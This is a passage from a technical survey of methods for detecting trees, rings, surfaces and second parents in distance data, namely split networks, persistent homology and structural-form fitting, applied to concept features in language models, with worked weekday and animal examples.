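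Suppose each animal and the plural add an offset of length 1, with all the offsets perpendicular to one another, and we measure squared distances. NeighborNet joins each singular to its plural first, so it loses the split between singular and plural. But the four splits are weakly compatible, so split decomposition recovers all of them. An analyst who used only NeighborNet might conclude that the model does not separate singular from plural.

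Bryant and Moulton ran into the same problem with 12 gene sequences from archaea, a group of single-celled organisms. An ancient duplication had produced two copies of a gene. In three of the species, the copies later exchanged material and became more alike. The copies therefore grouped both by type and by species, and no circular order could show both groupings for all three species. Bryant and Moulton used NeighborNet to find the affected species, then applied split decomposition to those species alone. The resulting network showed both groupings, but it could not be drawn flat.

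Split decomposition fails in some cases, such as the eight animals with three independent attributes. *Noisy*, which uses circular orders to find unreliable columns in gene alignments, says that distances between species are often circular or nearly circular. Language-model features may be less suitable because they can combine many independent attributes.

### Boxes and their causes

Noise also produces boxes. Suppose the true distances between four items fit a tree exactly, and each measured distance has an independent error with standard deviation σ. If the tree's middle edge is long compared with σ, the shorter side of the box averages about 0.8σ instead of zero. The distances alone do not show whether such a narrow box comes from measurement error or a weak second grouping.

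Bryant and Moulton's network of 135 human mitochondrial DNA sequences had boxes almost everywhere. They attributed these to sampling error, because there were many sequences and few informative positions. Some boxes surrounded one distant sequence whose place in the tree was uncertain, and those boxes disappeared when the researchers removed the sequence. One can test a set of features the same way by removing an outlying concept and checking whether the boxes remain.

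The boxes in the *Salmonella* network could be evidence that the bacteria had exchanged genetic material. Bryant and Moulton tested seven of the sequences and traced most of the conflict to one stretch of the gene. That stretch also varied more than the rest, so they could not rule out a change in the rate of evolution as a major cause.

A split network also does not identify parents. In the box formed by animal, mammal, sea animal and whale, the network doesn't show that animal is the broadest concept, because reversing the hierarchy would give the same distances. In an explicit network, by contrast, nodes represent inferred ancestors and edges run from parent to child. Bryant and Huson caution that the internal nodes of a split network usually do not correspond to ancestors. The same splits can even have several valid drawings with different internal nodes.

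A split network without boxes does not rule out a second parent either. *Distinguishing Convergence on Phylogenetic Networks* (Mitchell, 2016) shows that some evolutionary histories in which separate branches become more alike still produce distances that satisfy the four-point condition, so their split networks are trees.

### Checking a network

The SplitsTree programs report how well a network reproduces the distances, using

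fit = 1 − Σ (*d* − *p*)² / Σ *d*²,

where *d* is an original distance and *p* is the corresponding distance in the network. Bryant and Huson say that biological sequences usually score above 90%. A low score is a clear warning, but a high one means little without a comparison. For the weekdays on a ring, NeighborNet scores 100%, the average-linkage tree scores 90.6%, and a star that puts every two days 2 apart scores 85.7%. For random directions in 2,048 dimensions, a star with equal edges scores about 99.99%, because nearly all the distances are the same. It is more informative to compare the network's squared error with that of a star and a well-fitted tree.

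Resampling helps separate conflict from noise. One can measure the same concepts with several independent sets of prompts, build a network from each set, and record how often each split appears and with what weight. If two incompatible splits both appear nearly every time, noise in the prompts is an unlikely explanation. Resampling is especially important for the weights, because Bryant and Huson warn that calculating them can amplify small errors in the distances. But a consistent split can still reflect a bias shared by all the prompts, such as a common template, or be an artefact of the circular order.

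Split networks are easier to interpret for small sets of concepts. Bryant and Moulton found that parts of the mitochondrial network that looked treelike were full of boxes, which they could see only by manipulating the drawing. For more than a hundred or so items, a ranked list of weighted splits will often be more useful than a picture. A dictionary of thousands of latents is too large for either, so one has to select a group first.

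### Split networks of embeddings

Split networks of neural embeddings are rare, and there seems to be no published example for the concept features of a language model. The closest application is to speech. In *Neighbors and relatives*, Törö, Suni and Šimko (2025) compared 106 languages using a model that was trained to identify the language of a recording and represents each recording as 512 numbers. They transformed these numbers to emphasise differences between languages, averaged them across each language's recordings and computed cosine distances between the averages. From these distances they built both an average-linkage tree and a NeighborNet network.

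The two diagrams were broadly similar but placed some languages differently. The tree grouped Central and Northern Kurdish with Semitic languages. The network placed Central Kurdish near Arabic and Northern Kurdish near Turkish, which Törö and colleagues attribute to the influence of the majority languages where each is spoken. Mongolian was in a Central Asian group in the tree but beside Korean and Japanese in the network.

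These comparisons use the order of languages around the network rather than the weights of particular splits, so they are only weak evidence of conflicting relationships. Törö and colleagues conclude that a plain table of distances reflects the relationships better than either diagram. They also found that the tree depended on which languages they included. When they removed Breton, for example, French joined the Italic languages and Hebrew moved next to Persian.

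To test the tree's stability, they built 20 trees for 70 languages, each from a separate set of 50 recordings per language. Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian formed a group in all 20 trees, but this group joined the languages of northern Europe and the Mediterranean in only 25% of them. The recordings could have been too noisy to place the group, or the group could have strong ties in two directions, only one of which each tree could show. Applying NeighborNet to the same 20 samples could help distinguish these explanations, because one network could show both ties.

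## How does persistent homology find loops, and when does it miss or invent them?

A split network draws the week as 14 boxes, although the seven days lie on a single loop. Persistent homology, a method from topology, looks for loops directly. Like the quartet scores, it needs only a table of distances. It never finds a loop in distances that fit a tree, but it can miss distances that fit no tree, because some of those produce no loop either. Noise can also hide a real loop or create a false one.

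### Joining points at a growing scale

The method starts with separate points at scale zero and gradually increases the scale. It links two points once the scale reaches the distance between them, and fills in a triangle once all three sides are present. A loop is born when the link that closes it appears, and dies when filled triangles cover it. The range of scales between its birth and death is its bar. Topologists call this growing collection of links and triangles the Vietoris–Rips filtration.

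At any scale, the number of loops is

(links − points + separate pieces) − independent triangles.

The part in brackets counts the loops formed by the links alone. The last term counts the filled triangles, leaving out any whose outline is a combination of the outlines of triangles already counted.

If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, the distance between two days is 0.868, 1.564 or 1.950, depending on whether they are one, two or three steps apart.

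| Scale | Links | Loops in the links alone | Independent triangles | Loops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.868 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.868 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.564 | 14 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 1.950 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The links that appear at 1.564 add seven loops, but each loop is the edge of a triangle, such as Monday–Tuesday–Wednesday, and is filled immediately. At 1.950, triangles such as Monday–Wednesday–Friday appear, which surround the centre of the circle and so fill the remaining loop. The week therefore has one bar, from 0.868 to 1.950.

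The method can also record cavities, which are holes enclosed by a surface, and the scales at which separate groups of points merge. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) note in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* that the record of merges amounts to single-linkage clustering, which joins groups based on the distance between their closest members. This record forms a tree whatever the data look like, so only the loops and cavities can be evidence against a tree structure in the data.

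### Why a tree has no loops

Chan, Carlsson and Rabadan (2013), in *Topology of viral evolution*, give a theorem that distances from a tree produce no loop at any scale. For four points, this follows from the four-point condition. Suppose four points form a loop at scale ε, so each of its four sides is at most ε. Each pair of opposite sides then adds up to at most 2ε. In a tree, the sum of the two diagonals can't be larger than both of those sums, so it is also at most 2ε. At least one diagonal is therefore no longer than ε, and it divides the loop into two filled triangles. Longer loops in a tree always have such a shortcut too.

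When four points form a loop, its bar runs from the length of the longest side to the length of the shorter diagonal, and the bar is never longer than the δ of those four points. For the unit square, the bar's length and δ are both 0.414.

Bars also limit how well any tree can fit. If a tree reproduces every distance to within *e*, a loop born at scale *b* must die by *b* + 2*e*, because the tree's own distances have no loop at scale *b* + *e*. The largest error of any tree is therefore at least half the length of the longest bar. For the weekdays, that is 0.54, whereas the worst δ showed only that the error is at least 0.19. The weekday bound can't be improved, because a star that puts every two days 1.41 apart has a largest error of 0.54.

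### Loops in the history of viruses

Chan and colleagues used the theorem to detect reticulation, the rejoining of branches in a phylogeny. The genome of an influenza virus consists of separate segments. When two strains infect the same cell, their offspring can combine segments from both, which biologists call reassortment. The history of a single segment should still fit a tree, but the history of the whole genome may not.

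Chan and colleagues' results followed this pattern. They found no significant loops in data sets of up to 1,000 influenza genomes when they measured distances on one segment unaffected by reassortment. In avian influenza, they found no loops in either of the segments for the two main surface proteins, but many when they joined segments into one sequence. In HIV, they found loops even within single genes, as expected for a virus that recombines at many points along its genome. They found none in West Nile virus, in which recombination is rare or absent.

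They also used the number of loops per year as a lower bound on the rate of reassortment, after checking in simulations that the two rise together. The bound was about 22 events a year for avian influenza and less than one for human H3N2 influenza. Some cavities corresponded to mixtures of more than two strains. One enclosed the 2013 H7N9 strain, whose segments came from three lineages.

Comparing one segment with several may have a counterpart in language models. An analyst could measure distances between the model's representations of animals along the directions for biological class alone, then for habitat alone, then for both together. If loops appeared only in the combined distances, the two classifications would be the likely source of the conflict.

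### How long a bar should be

The bar for a perfect ring depends on how many points lie on it. If twelve months are spaced evenly on the same circle, neighbouring months are 0.518 apart, and the first triangle to enclose the centre joins every fourth month, with sides of 1.732. The bar therefore runs from 0.518 to 1.732.

| Points | Birth | Death | Length | Death / birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 1 | 1.414 | 0.414 | 1.41 |
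| Seven on a circle of radius 1 | 0.868 | 1.950 | 1.082 | 2.25 |
| Twelve on a circle of radius 1 | 0.518 | 1.732 | 1.214 | 3.35 |

A rule that accepted only bars longer than 1.1 would detect the months and miss the weekdays, although both lie exactly on the same circle. As the number of points grows, the birth approaches zero and the death approaches 1.732. A threshold must therefore depend on both the number of points and the overall scale of the distances.

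Existing rules of thumb mostly assume large sets. Perea (2018), in *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles*, uses a loop to assign angles only if its death is more than twice its birth. A loop of evenly spaced points needs at least seven points to pass, so the unit square fails. The weekdays pass. Blumberg, Carrière and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampling, Aligning, and Averaging to Find Circular Coordinates in Recurrent Time Series*, describe a common check that the chosen scale is well above the typical distance from a point to its third-nearest neighbour. The weekdays arguably fail this check, because that distance is 1.564 and no scale within the bar exceeds it by more than a quarter.

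### Squared distances give the same loops

Links appear in order of distance, so which loops form depends only on the ranking of the distances. Squaring the distances preserves their ranking, so it changes the loops' births and deaths but can't create or remove a loop. For example, the bar for the unit square becomes 1 to 2, and the bar for the weekdays becomes 0.753 to 3.802.

This makes persistent homology less sensitive than δ to the choice between plain and squared distances. In a hierarchy where each concept adds its own perpendicular offset, the squared distances fit a tree exactly, so they produce no loops. The plain distances have the same ranking, so they produce none either. In the example where dog and hawk lay far from their parents, the quartet test gave the wrong answer with plain distances, but persistent homology finds no loops with either kind of distance.

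The choice between plain and squared distances still matters for any rule based on the length of a bar. Squaring lengthens bars at large scales relative to those at small scales, so it can change which bar is the longest. It also squares the ratio of death to birth, so a ring of six evenly spaced points fails Perea's test with plain distances but passes with squared ones. Researchers should therefore choose the distance before they see the results, as they should with the hypothesis in the quartet test.

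### Giving each point an angle

A bar shows that a loop exists, but not where each point lies on it. Persistent cohomology, a closely related calculation, can assign each point an angle. It labels each link with a number so that the numbers sum to 0 around every filled triangle and to 1 around the loop. For the days of the week at a scale of 0.868, one such labelling gives 1 to the link from Sunday to Monday and 0 to the other six.

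This labelling puts the whole turn into one link. A method that Perea credits to de Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson spreads it out. It assigns a number *f* to each point and chooses these numbers to minimise

Σ (α(*x*, *y*) + *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))²,

where α(*x*, *y*) is the original label on the link from *x* to *y*, and the sum runs over all links. In the week, each of the seven links ends up with 1/7. Adding them up from Monday puts Tuesday at 1/7 of a turn, Wednesday at 2/7, and so on.

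The angles depend on which days are linked, not on how long the links are. If the days were unevenly spaced but the same seven links were present, each link would still get 1/7 of a turn, so the uneven ring would look even.

With many points, the distortion depends on how densely they cover the loop. *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (Paik and Park, 2023) shows that the angle changes quickly where points are sparse and slowly where they are dense. In a large set of points linked at a fixed scale, the angle changes at a rate inversely proportional to the square of the density. If half of a circle has twice the density of the other half, the dense half gets about a fifth of the turn. Activations from ordinary text would have this problem if the text mentioned some days more often than others.

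Paik and Park counteract the effect by weighting the links or by penalising large steps more heavily than squaring them would. Blumberg and colleagues discard points at random, with a higher probability in crowded regions. They do this several times, compute angles for each sample, align the circles and average the angles.

Perea instead computes the angles from a few landmarks and extends them to any point within a chosen radius of a landmark. An analyst could take the seven weekday averages as landmarks and find an angle for a word such as "weekend". The radius must lie between the loop's birth and half its death, or between 0.868 and 0.975 for the weekdays. A point at the centre is 1 unit from every day, so it gets no angle. Blumberg and colleagues warn that landmarks make the result sensitive to outliers.

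### Matching a loop to a known quantity

An angle is useful only if someone can say what it measures. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) introduces CIRCOL, a method that compares a detected loop with a list of candidate angles the analyst supplies. For weekday activations, the list might include the day of the week and the hour of the day.

For each link, CIRCOL measures the change in a candidate angle, going the shorter way round the circle. It then calculates the candidate's projection, which estimates how many turns the angle makes during one trip round the loop, and a weighted sum of the squared changes, with weights that correct for uneven density. CIRCOL goes through the candidates from the lowest sum to the highest and keeps each one that explains something the candidates already kept do not, until it has as many candidates as loops.

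On an artificial circle, the true angle had a projection of 1. Angles that turned two and three times as fast had projections of 2 and 3 but about four and nine times the penalty, so CIRCOL selected the true angle. Smooth quantities that never completed a turn had projections of zero. Grande and Meilă also prove that when a loop comes from sampling and not from the underlying shape, every smooth candidate has a projection of zero on it. A good match is therefore some evidence that the loop is real, but a poor match may only mean that the list lacked the right candidate.

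They then tested CIRCOL on simulations of three small molecules, using a long list of torsion angles (rotations around chemical bonds). In ethanol, it found two loops and matched each to one torsion angle. Other torsion angles were valid measurements of the molecule, but they either did not go round either loop or mixed the two with a higher penalty.

The last test used recordings from a mouse's brain. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a preferred direction, so their joint activity should form a ring. When the list included the mouse's tracked direction, the projection for that direction was close to 1. Grande and Meilă then removed that direction from the list, chose seven cells and gave CIRCOL a candidate for each of the 360 possible cyclic orders. CIRCOL selected the correct order without using any information about the mouse's direction. This was easier than explaining an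 unknown loop, because they had chosen cells whose preferred directions covered the circle and knew that one of the 360 candidates was right.

Grande and Meilă acknowledge that the method needs a strong loop to begin with and that finding loops takes a lot of computation for large sets. Their mathematical guarantee assumes noise-free points on a smooth shape, with the number of points and the number of neighbours of each point growing without limit. Seven weekday averages are very far from those conditions. Even a perfect match to the day of the week would not show whether the arcs between the days mean anything.

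### Missing points and extra points

Omitting a single point can greatly shorten a loop's bar. Without Sunday, the ring closes only when the scale reaches the distance from Saturday to Monday, so the loop's birth rises from 0.868 to 1.564 and its bar shrinks from 1.082 to 0.386. Without Saturday and Sunday, the ring could close only at 1.950, the distance from Friday to Monday. Every pair is linked at that scale, so no loop appears.

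An extra point can do as much damage. A point at the centre of the ring is 1 unit from every day, so at a scale of 1 it forms a filled triangle with each pair of neighbouring days. These triangles fill the ring, and the bar shrinks to a length of 0.132. If a model places the general word "day" near the centre of its weekdays, an analyst who includes that word may miss the loop.

Persistent homology can also easily miss a second parent, for a related reason. Emmett and Rabadan (2015), in *Quantifying Reticulation in Phylogenetic Complexes Using Homology*, studied the genetic sequences 000, 100, 010 and 111, defining the distance between two sequences as the number of positions where they differ. Under their assumptions about mutation, no tree can explain the four sequences, yet persistent homology finds no loop.

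The same four codes can describe animal, mammal, sea animal and whale, with the last digit standing for what is unique to whales. If every attribute adds a perpendicular offset of length 1, the squared distances between the concepts are the same as those between the sequences. Whale is then √2 from each of its parents, mammal and sea animal, which are also √2 apart. The link between the parents appears at the same scale as the links that would close the loop, so no loop forms, although the quartet test still detects the conflict.

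A loop appears only if whale's own offset is shorter than the offsets of both its parents. Averaging several sea mammals can shorten it. If four sea mammals have mutually perpendicular offsets of length 1, their average has an offset of 0.5, and a loop appears from 1.118 to 1.414.

Emmett and Rabadan instead infer the missing ancestor. They take the majority digit at each position of three sequences, add the result to the set and repeat until they get no new sequences. From 100, 010 and 111 they obtain 110, which in the animal example would be a sea mammal with no features unique to whales. Adding 110 to the set produces the expected loop.

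However, the added points can create too many loops. In one example, explaining five sequences requires at least two exchanges of genetic material, but the original set gave no loops and the enlarged set gave four. For 11 fruit-fly sequences, the original set again gave no loops, while the enlarged set had 46 points and gave 32 loops. An older test had indicated six exchanges. Emmett and Rabadan caution that individual loops in the enlarged set no longer correspond to individual exchanges.

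### Noise in many dimensions

In two dimensions, noise mainly moves points into the middle of a ring, so the loop dies early. In many dimensions, the middle stays empty, but Damrich and colleagues show that the loop can still disappear because the distances between points all become similar.

In one experiment, points lay on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25 added to every coordinate. This noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance, while the largest squared distance on the circle is only 4. Points that were almost together end up about 2.5 apart, and points on opposite sides end up about 3.2 apart. The amount added to the squared distance also varies between pairs, with a standard deviation of about 1.25, which changes the order of the distances. As a result, persistent homology could fail to distinguish the true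 loop from the many accidental ones.

Activations in language models have thousands of dimensions, so even a little noise in each could have this effect. In the 50-dimensional example, each point's noise has a typical length of 1.77, and averaging 100 independent measurements of each point would reduce it to 0.18. Averaging doesn't remove word-specific offsets. If each weekday has its own perpendicular offset of length 3, persistent homology still finds the loop because the ranking of distances between points is unchanged, but the loop's bar shrinks from 1.082 to 0.339.

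Damrich and colleagues recommend a different remedy for large sets of points. They link each point to its nearest neighbours, then measure distance by random walks along the links. One such measure, the effective resistance, starts from

(*H*ᵢⱼ + *H*ⱼᵢ) / vol,

where *H*ᵢⱼ is the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from point *i* to point *j*, and vol is the total number of link ends. They subtract a correction, because in large networks this quantity depends almost entirely on how many neighbours the two points have.

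Distances based on walks take every route between two points into account, so one false link across the ring affects them much less than it affects the shortest path. When Damrich and colleagues added ten random links to a ring of 1,000 points, each already linked to its 15 nearest neighbours, the links badly distorted the shortest paths but hardly changed the effective resistance. With walk-based distances, persistent homology recovered the circle in 50 dimensions and also found the cell-division cycle in measurements of gene activity from single cells.

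This remedy may not suit weekdays. Averaging the activations for each day leaves only seven points, too few for a network of nearest neighbours. Using the individual activations gives thousands of points, but if they form seven separate clusters, as the web-text experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest, nearly all the nearest neighbours of a Monday activation will be other Monday activations. The network could then split into seven disconnected pieces, and a random walk could not get from one day to another.

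Projecting the activations onto a few principal components also removes noise, but the researcher has to choose how many to keep. Persistent homology can work with more than two components, so it can detect a bent loop, such as the ring of months that Prieto and colleagues found, without needing a plane that shows the loop clearly.

### Loops that appear by chance

Small sets often contain a loop by chance. Four points form one whenever the two largest of their six distances have no point in common. If all rankings of the distances are equally likely, as they nearly are for random directions in many dimensions, a loop appears one time in five. In 2,048 dimensions, the bars of these loops are very short, about 0.007 on average. A loop among four concepts is therefore weak evidence unless its bar is much longer than chance would produce.

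An open curve can also produce a loop if its ends are close. Many points along five sixths of a circle of radius 1 give a bar from 1 to 1.732, because the ends are 1 apart and a link joins them once the scale reaches that distance. The years in GPT-2 lie on an open curve, so they could produce such a bar if its ends were close enough.

To test whether a bar is longer than expected, one can compute the longest bar in each of many random sets and count how many are at least as long as the observed bar. If *k* of *m* are, the estimated probability of getting a bar that long by chance is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) includes a shuffle control of this general kind in its software for finding rings in recordings of neurons.

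The comparisons used for quartet scores also work here: shuffled distances, random points with the same spread along each principal component, and noisy versions of a fitted tree. Shuffling the real values of each component separately is one way to make the random points, and it breaks the relation between components that makes a ring. It matters less here if shuffled distances violate the triangle inequality, because adding the same large number to every distance would restore it without changing the lengths of the bars. A tree without noise has no bars, so the noisy trees show how long a bar noise alone can produce.

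Searching a whole dictionary also produces false positives because it involves many tests. Engels and colleagues divided the latents of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups. If someone tested each group at the 1% level, about ten would pass even if none contained a real loop. The simplest correction divides the overall error rate by the number of groups. An overall rate of 5% then requires a p-value of at most 0.00005 for each group, which requires at least 19,999 random sets per group.

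Repeating a successful test with new prompts would show whether the loop came from noise in the first prompts, but it would not rule out an accidental loop in the positions of the words themselves, because those positions stay much the same across sets of prompts. The order of the points is a separate check, since seven points are unlikely to fall in calendar order by chance, however long the bar is.

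### Applications to language models

Few, if any, published studies appear to apply persistent homology to the concept features or dictionary directions of a language model. The evidence that weekdays and months form rings comes from plots, measures of fit and interventions, rather than from comparing persistence bars with those of random sets.

Tests on all the activations in a layer would not fill this gap, because a loop among tokens could reflect grammar or word order, as could a quartet score computed from them. To show that a particular concept, such as the week, has a ring, the analyst needs to choose one set of points per concept before looking for loops.

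Gupta and colleagues measured angles of 44 to 60 degrees between adjacent days in Llama 3.1 8B, which gives some idea of what such a test would find for the week. If all seven days lay at the same distance from the centre, the loop would be born at 1 radius, the distance across the widest gap, and die between 1.83 and 1.95 radii. The bar would be clear, but shorter than for an evenly spaced week. It would narrowly fail Perea's condition because the loop would die at less than twice the distance at which it was born. In the full activation space, differences between the days outside the plane of the ring would probably shorten the bar further relative to its birth.

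## How can a cycle be told from a second parent, a surface or noise?

The four-point condition fails for a ring of weekdays, a whale feature with two parent categories, a patch of colours on a surface, and a set of unrelated features whose distances differ slightly. Split networks and persistent homology can distinguish some of these cases but not others. Planting known structures and running all three tests on them would show which cases can be distinguished.

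### Six planted structures

The table uses straight-line distances. The hierarchy has eight items at the ends of three levels of two-way branching, with perpendicular offsets of equal length at each level. The line and the ring each have seven evenly spaced items, and the ring has a radius of 1. The patch has one item in the middle and six around it, each 1 unit from the middle and from its neighbours. The crossed attributes are two yes-or-no properties whose four combinations are the corners of a unit square. The cloud consists of random directions in 2,048 dimensions.

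| Planted structure | Average quartet ratio | Split network | Loop bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 0 | a tree | none |
| Line | 0 | a chain with no boxes | none |
| Ring | 0.44 | many boxes | one, from 0.868 to 1.950 |
| Filled patch | 0.51 | many boxes, imperfect fit | none |
| Two crossed attributes | 1 | one box | one, from 1 to 1.414 |
| Nearly equidistant cloud | about 0.5 | a star with tiny boxes | very short ones, by chance |

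The line passes every test for a tree, although none of its items stands above the others. It can be recognized from the fitted tree, which is a chain with only two ends. The line also fails the quartet test when the distances are squared. The hierarchy in the table passes with both the original and the squared distances because all its items are equally far from the top, which makes the distances an ultrametric.

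The ratio barely distinguishes the ring, the patch and the cloud. Gromov's δ, divided by the largest distance, averages 0.147 for the ring, 0.129 for the patch and about 0.007 for the cloud, so it separates the cloud from the other two. Neither score separates the ring from the patch.

Persistent homology does separate them, but here the result depends on one item. Without its middle item, the patch is a ring of six with a bar from 1 to 1.732. When that item is included, triangles fill the whole hexagon as soon as the first links appear. Six vivid hues would therefore look like a ring, and adding grey could remove the loop. That would be correct for colours, because grey is a colour. Adding the general word "day" to the weekdays could also fill their ring, but "day" is not an eighth weekday, so losing the loop would not show that the weekdays lack a cycle.

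NeighborNet also cannot represent the middle item well, because it places every item on a circle. Calendar order reproduces the ring's distances exactly, but no circular order does so for the patch. A poor fit can therefore indicate that some items lie in the interior of a surface, although noise also worsens the fit.

Patches can also have loops. On a square grid, each cell gives a bar from 1 to 1.414, the same as the crossed attributes. A four-by-four grid of points has nine of these bars and none longer. Many short bars of similar length suggest a regular grid of items more than a ring.

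The row for crossed attributes is the least stable because it depends on the items differing only in those two attributes. If whale also has its own offset, equal in length to its parents' offsets, the loop disappears but the ratio stays at 1.

### The seasons as two attributes

Four seasons evenly spaced on a ring form a square, and so do the four combinations of two yes-or-no attributes of equal strength. If each season begins at a solstice or an equinox, days are longer than nights in spring and summer, and days are getting longer in winter and spring. These two attributes identify each season and put the four in calendar order around the square. No test on the six distances between the seasons can therefore show whether a model represents a cycle or two attributes.

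Adding the months can distinguish a ring from the two attributes. January, February and March fall mostly in winter on this definition, so they would share winter's corner if the model had only the two attributes, but would spread out on a ring. For a ring of radius 1, the four seasons alone give a bar from 1.414 to 2. Twelve months spread around the same ring give a bar from 0.518 to 1.732, while twelve months stacked on the four corners still give one from 1.414 to 2.

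The two accounts also predict different distances. On an evenly spaced ring, March is equally far from February and April. With season attributes, March is farther from April than from February, because the boundary between winter and spring falls between March and April. One can estimate the ring's radius, or the lengths of the attribute offsets, from the distances among nine of the months, then predict the distances that involve the other three. The calendar fixes each month's position in advance, so the ring can't fit better by rearranging them.

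More attributes can imitate a ring more closely. The seven splits that reproduce the weekday ring are seven overlapping categories, each containing three consecutive days, and the distances don't rule them out. But the ring is simpler because it needs only an order and a radius, which is a reason to prefer it unless the categories explain something else.

### Parents and firing patterns

Distances to a parent can mislead when the parents are added to the set of items to check for a suspected second parent. Suppose mammal and sea animal each add an offset to animal. Whale has both of these offsets plus one of its own, while sparrow adds only its own offset to animal. If all the offsets are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance from mammal to whale is 2, from the sea-animal offset and whale's own. The squared distance from mammal to sparrow is also 2, although a sparrow is not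 a mammal.

The direction from animal to mammal is more useful. Measured along it, whale and dog should lie near 1, and shark and sparrow near 0. One should estimate the direction from other words, so that overlapping word lists don't produce the result. The same measurement helps with cycles. Along the direction from winter to summer, the values for months on a ring would follow a cosine curve, whereas the values for months with a yes-or-no attribute would fall into two groups.

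Records of which tokens each latent fires on provide evidence that distances between latents do not. If whale has two parents and the dictionary has a latent for each, both should fire on whale tokens, and each should also fire on some tokens where the other does not. If latents tile a ring with some overlap, each fires on some of the same tokens as each of its two neighbours, and following the overlaps from latent to latent leads back to the start. If they tile a surface, a latent in the interior overlaps with neighbours on every side.

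This check fails when latents exclude one another completely, as seven latents for seven weekdays might. Absorption can also stop a parent latent from firing. With only four seasons, latents that each cover two neighbouring seasons have the same firing pattern as latents for "long days" and "lengthening days", so telling a cycle from a second parent requires more items.

### Choosing among trees, rings, chains and grids

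Instead of running separate tests, one can fit several shapes to the same data and compare them. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The discovery of structural form*, proposed a general way to do this. A form *F* is a kind of graph, such as a tree, ring, chain or grid, and a structure *S* is a particular graph of that kind with the items placed on it. Given data *D* about the items, the method looks for the form and structure with the highest value of

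log *P*(*D* | *S*) + log *P*(*S* | *F*) + log *P*(*F*).

The first term is high when items that are close in the graph have similar properties. The second excludes any graph that breaks the rules of its form, such as a ring in which some node does not have exactly two neighbours. It also penalises forms that allow more structures, because the probabilities of all the structures a form allows must add up to 1, which leaves less for each.

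Kemp and Tenenbaum's method found a tree for animals, a ring for colours and a chain for US Supreme Court judges, ordered from liberal to conservative. But it can choose only from the forms on its list. If the list doesn't include a tree with extra links, the method has to put a whale on a single branch.

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, drop the list and allow any graph. Their score is

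Σ log *P*(*f* | *S*) − β × (number of edges),

where the sum runs over the properties *f* in the data and β sets the price of an edge. Rings, trees and chains all have few edges, so the penalty can lead to them without naming them.

This method found a ring in people's ratings of how similar 14 colours look. For 33 animals with 102 properties, it found a tree-like backbone with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals, plus links across the tree that placed the aquatic mammals near the fish and penguins. We would hope to see this pattern if a whale has two parent categories, but the links show only similarity and do not identify the shared category.

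Lake and colleagues also generated data from known graphs and ran the search ten times on each. It recovered the ring and the tree every time. It never recovered the chain exactly, because merging the last two items at each end saves an edge, and it recovered an irregular flat network exactly in only three runs. This test favours the method, because the data came from the same kind of graph that the method assumes. The researchers know of no general rule for setting β, and they used 6 for small datasets and 18 for two large ones to make the results easier to interpret.

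Neither method was built for language models. Each coordinate of an activation could serve as a property, but both methods treat properties as independent, and the coordinates are correlated. Counting 2,048 of them as separate pieces of evidence could make slight support for one shape look overwhelming.

*Extended Similarity Trees* (Corter and Tversky, 1986) represents overlapping clusters by adding marked segments to a tree, which provides a shape for second parents. A tree of animals could put whales among the mammals and use a mark to record what they share with sharks and squid. Adding such a tree to the list of shapes would let one test whether the extra mark improves the predictions enough to justify including it.

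### Telling a tree from a plane

Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, studied the narrower choice between a tree and a two-dimensional layout. They generated distances from each, added noise, and fitted both models to every data set with standard programs of the time. The model that generated the data fitted better at every noise level. For most of some twenty real data sets, either the tree or the layout fitted clearly better.

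They also found two properties of the distances that help tell the models apart before any fitting. One is skewness, which measures how lopsided the spread of distances is. In a balanced hierarchy, most pairs of items sit on different main branches, so most distances are close to the maximum and only a few are short. Distances between points scattered over a plane don't cluster near the maximum in this way.

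The other property is the share of elongated triangles, which have two long sides and one short one. A high share points to a tree, because the two longest sides of every triangle in an ultrametric are equal, so each triangle is elongated unless all three sides are equal. We count a triangle as elongated when its middle side is at least as close in length to the longest side as to the shortest. The share is then 100% for the planted hierarchy, 63% for the line, 60% for the ring and 57% for the patch. It is about half for the cloud, because the three sides vary almost independently. This measure therefore separates the line from the hierarchy, which the plain quartet test couldn't do, but it is little use for separating the line, ring and patch from one another.

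Choosing between a tree and a plane also can't distinguish a cycle from a filled surface or two crossed attributes, since all three can lie in a plane. The weekdays form a flat ring, so a plane would fit them better than a tree, but that wouldn't show that the middle of the ring is empty.

One can also compare a tree and a plane by how well each predicts data that was not used to fit it. Lake and colleagues tested both against people's judgements about whether a new property of some mammals or cities would extend to others. For mammals, the tree's predictions correlated with the judgements at 0.95 and 0.90 in two tasks, and the plane's at 0.84 and 0.72. For cities, the plane did better in all three tasks. A similar test on a language model would compare how well each shape predicts the model's own answers to such questions.

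### Supervised multidimensional scaling

*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compares shapes directly in language-model activations. Ordinary multidimensional scaling places items so that the distances between them match a given table. The supervised version starts from labels, such as dates, and a hypothesis about how far apart they should be. It then looks for a linear projection of the activations that produces those distances.

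If *x*ᵢ is an activation and *y*ᵢ its label, the method chooses the projection *W* that minimises

Σ ( ‖*W*(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)‖² − *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)² )²,

where *d* is the distance that the hypothesis assigns. For a circle, the labels run from 0 to 1 around the year, and *d* is the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. The researchers then measure the error on activations that they did not use to fit *W*. This measure, called stress, is

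*S* = Σ ( ‖*Wx*ᵢ − *Wx*ⱼ‖ − *d*ᵢⱼ )² / Σ *d*ᵢⱼ².

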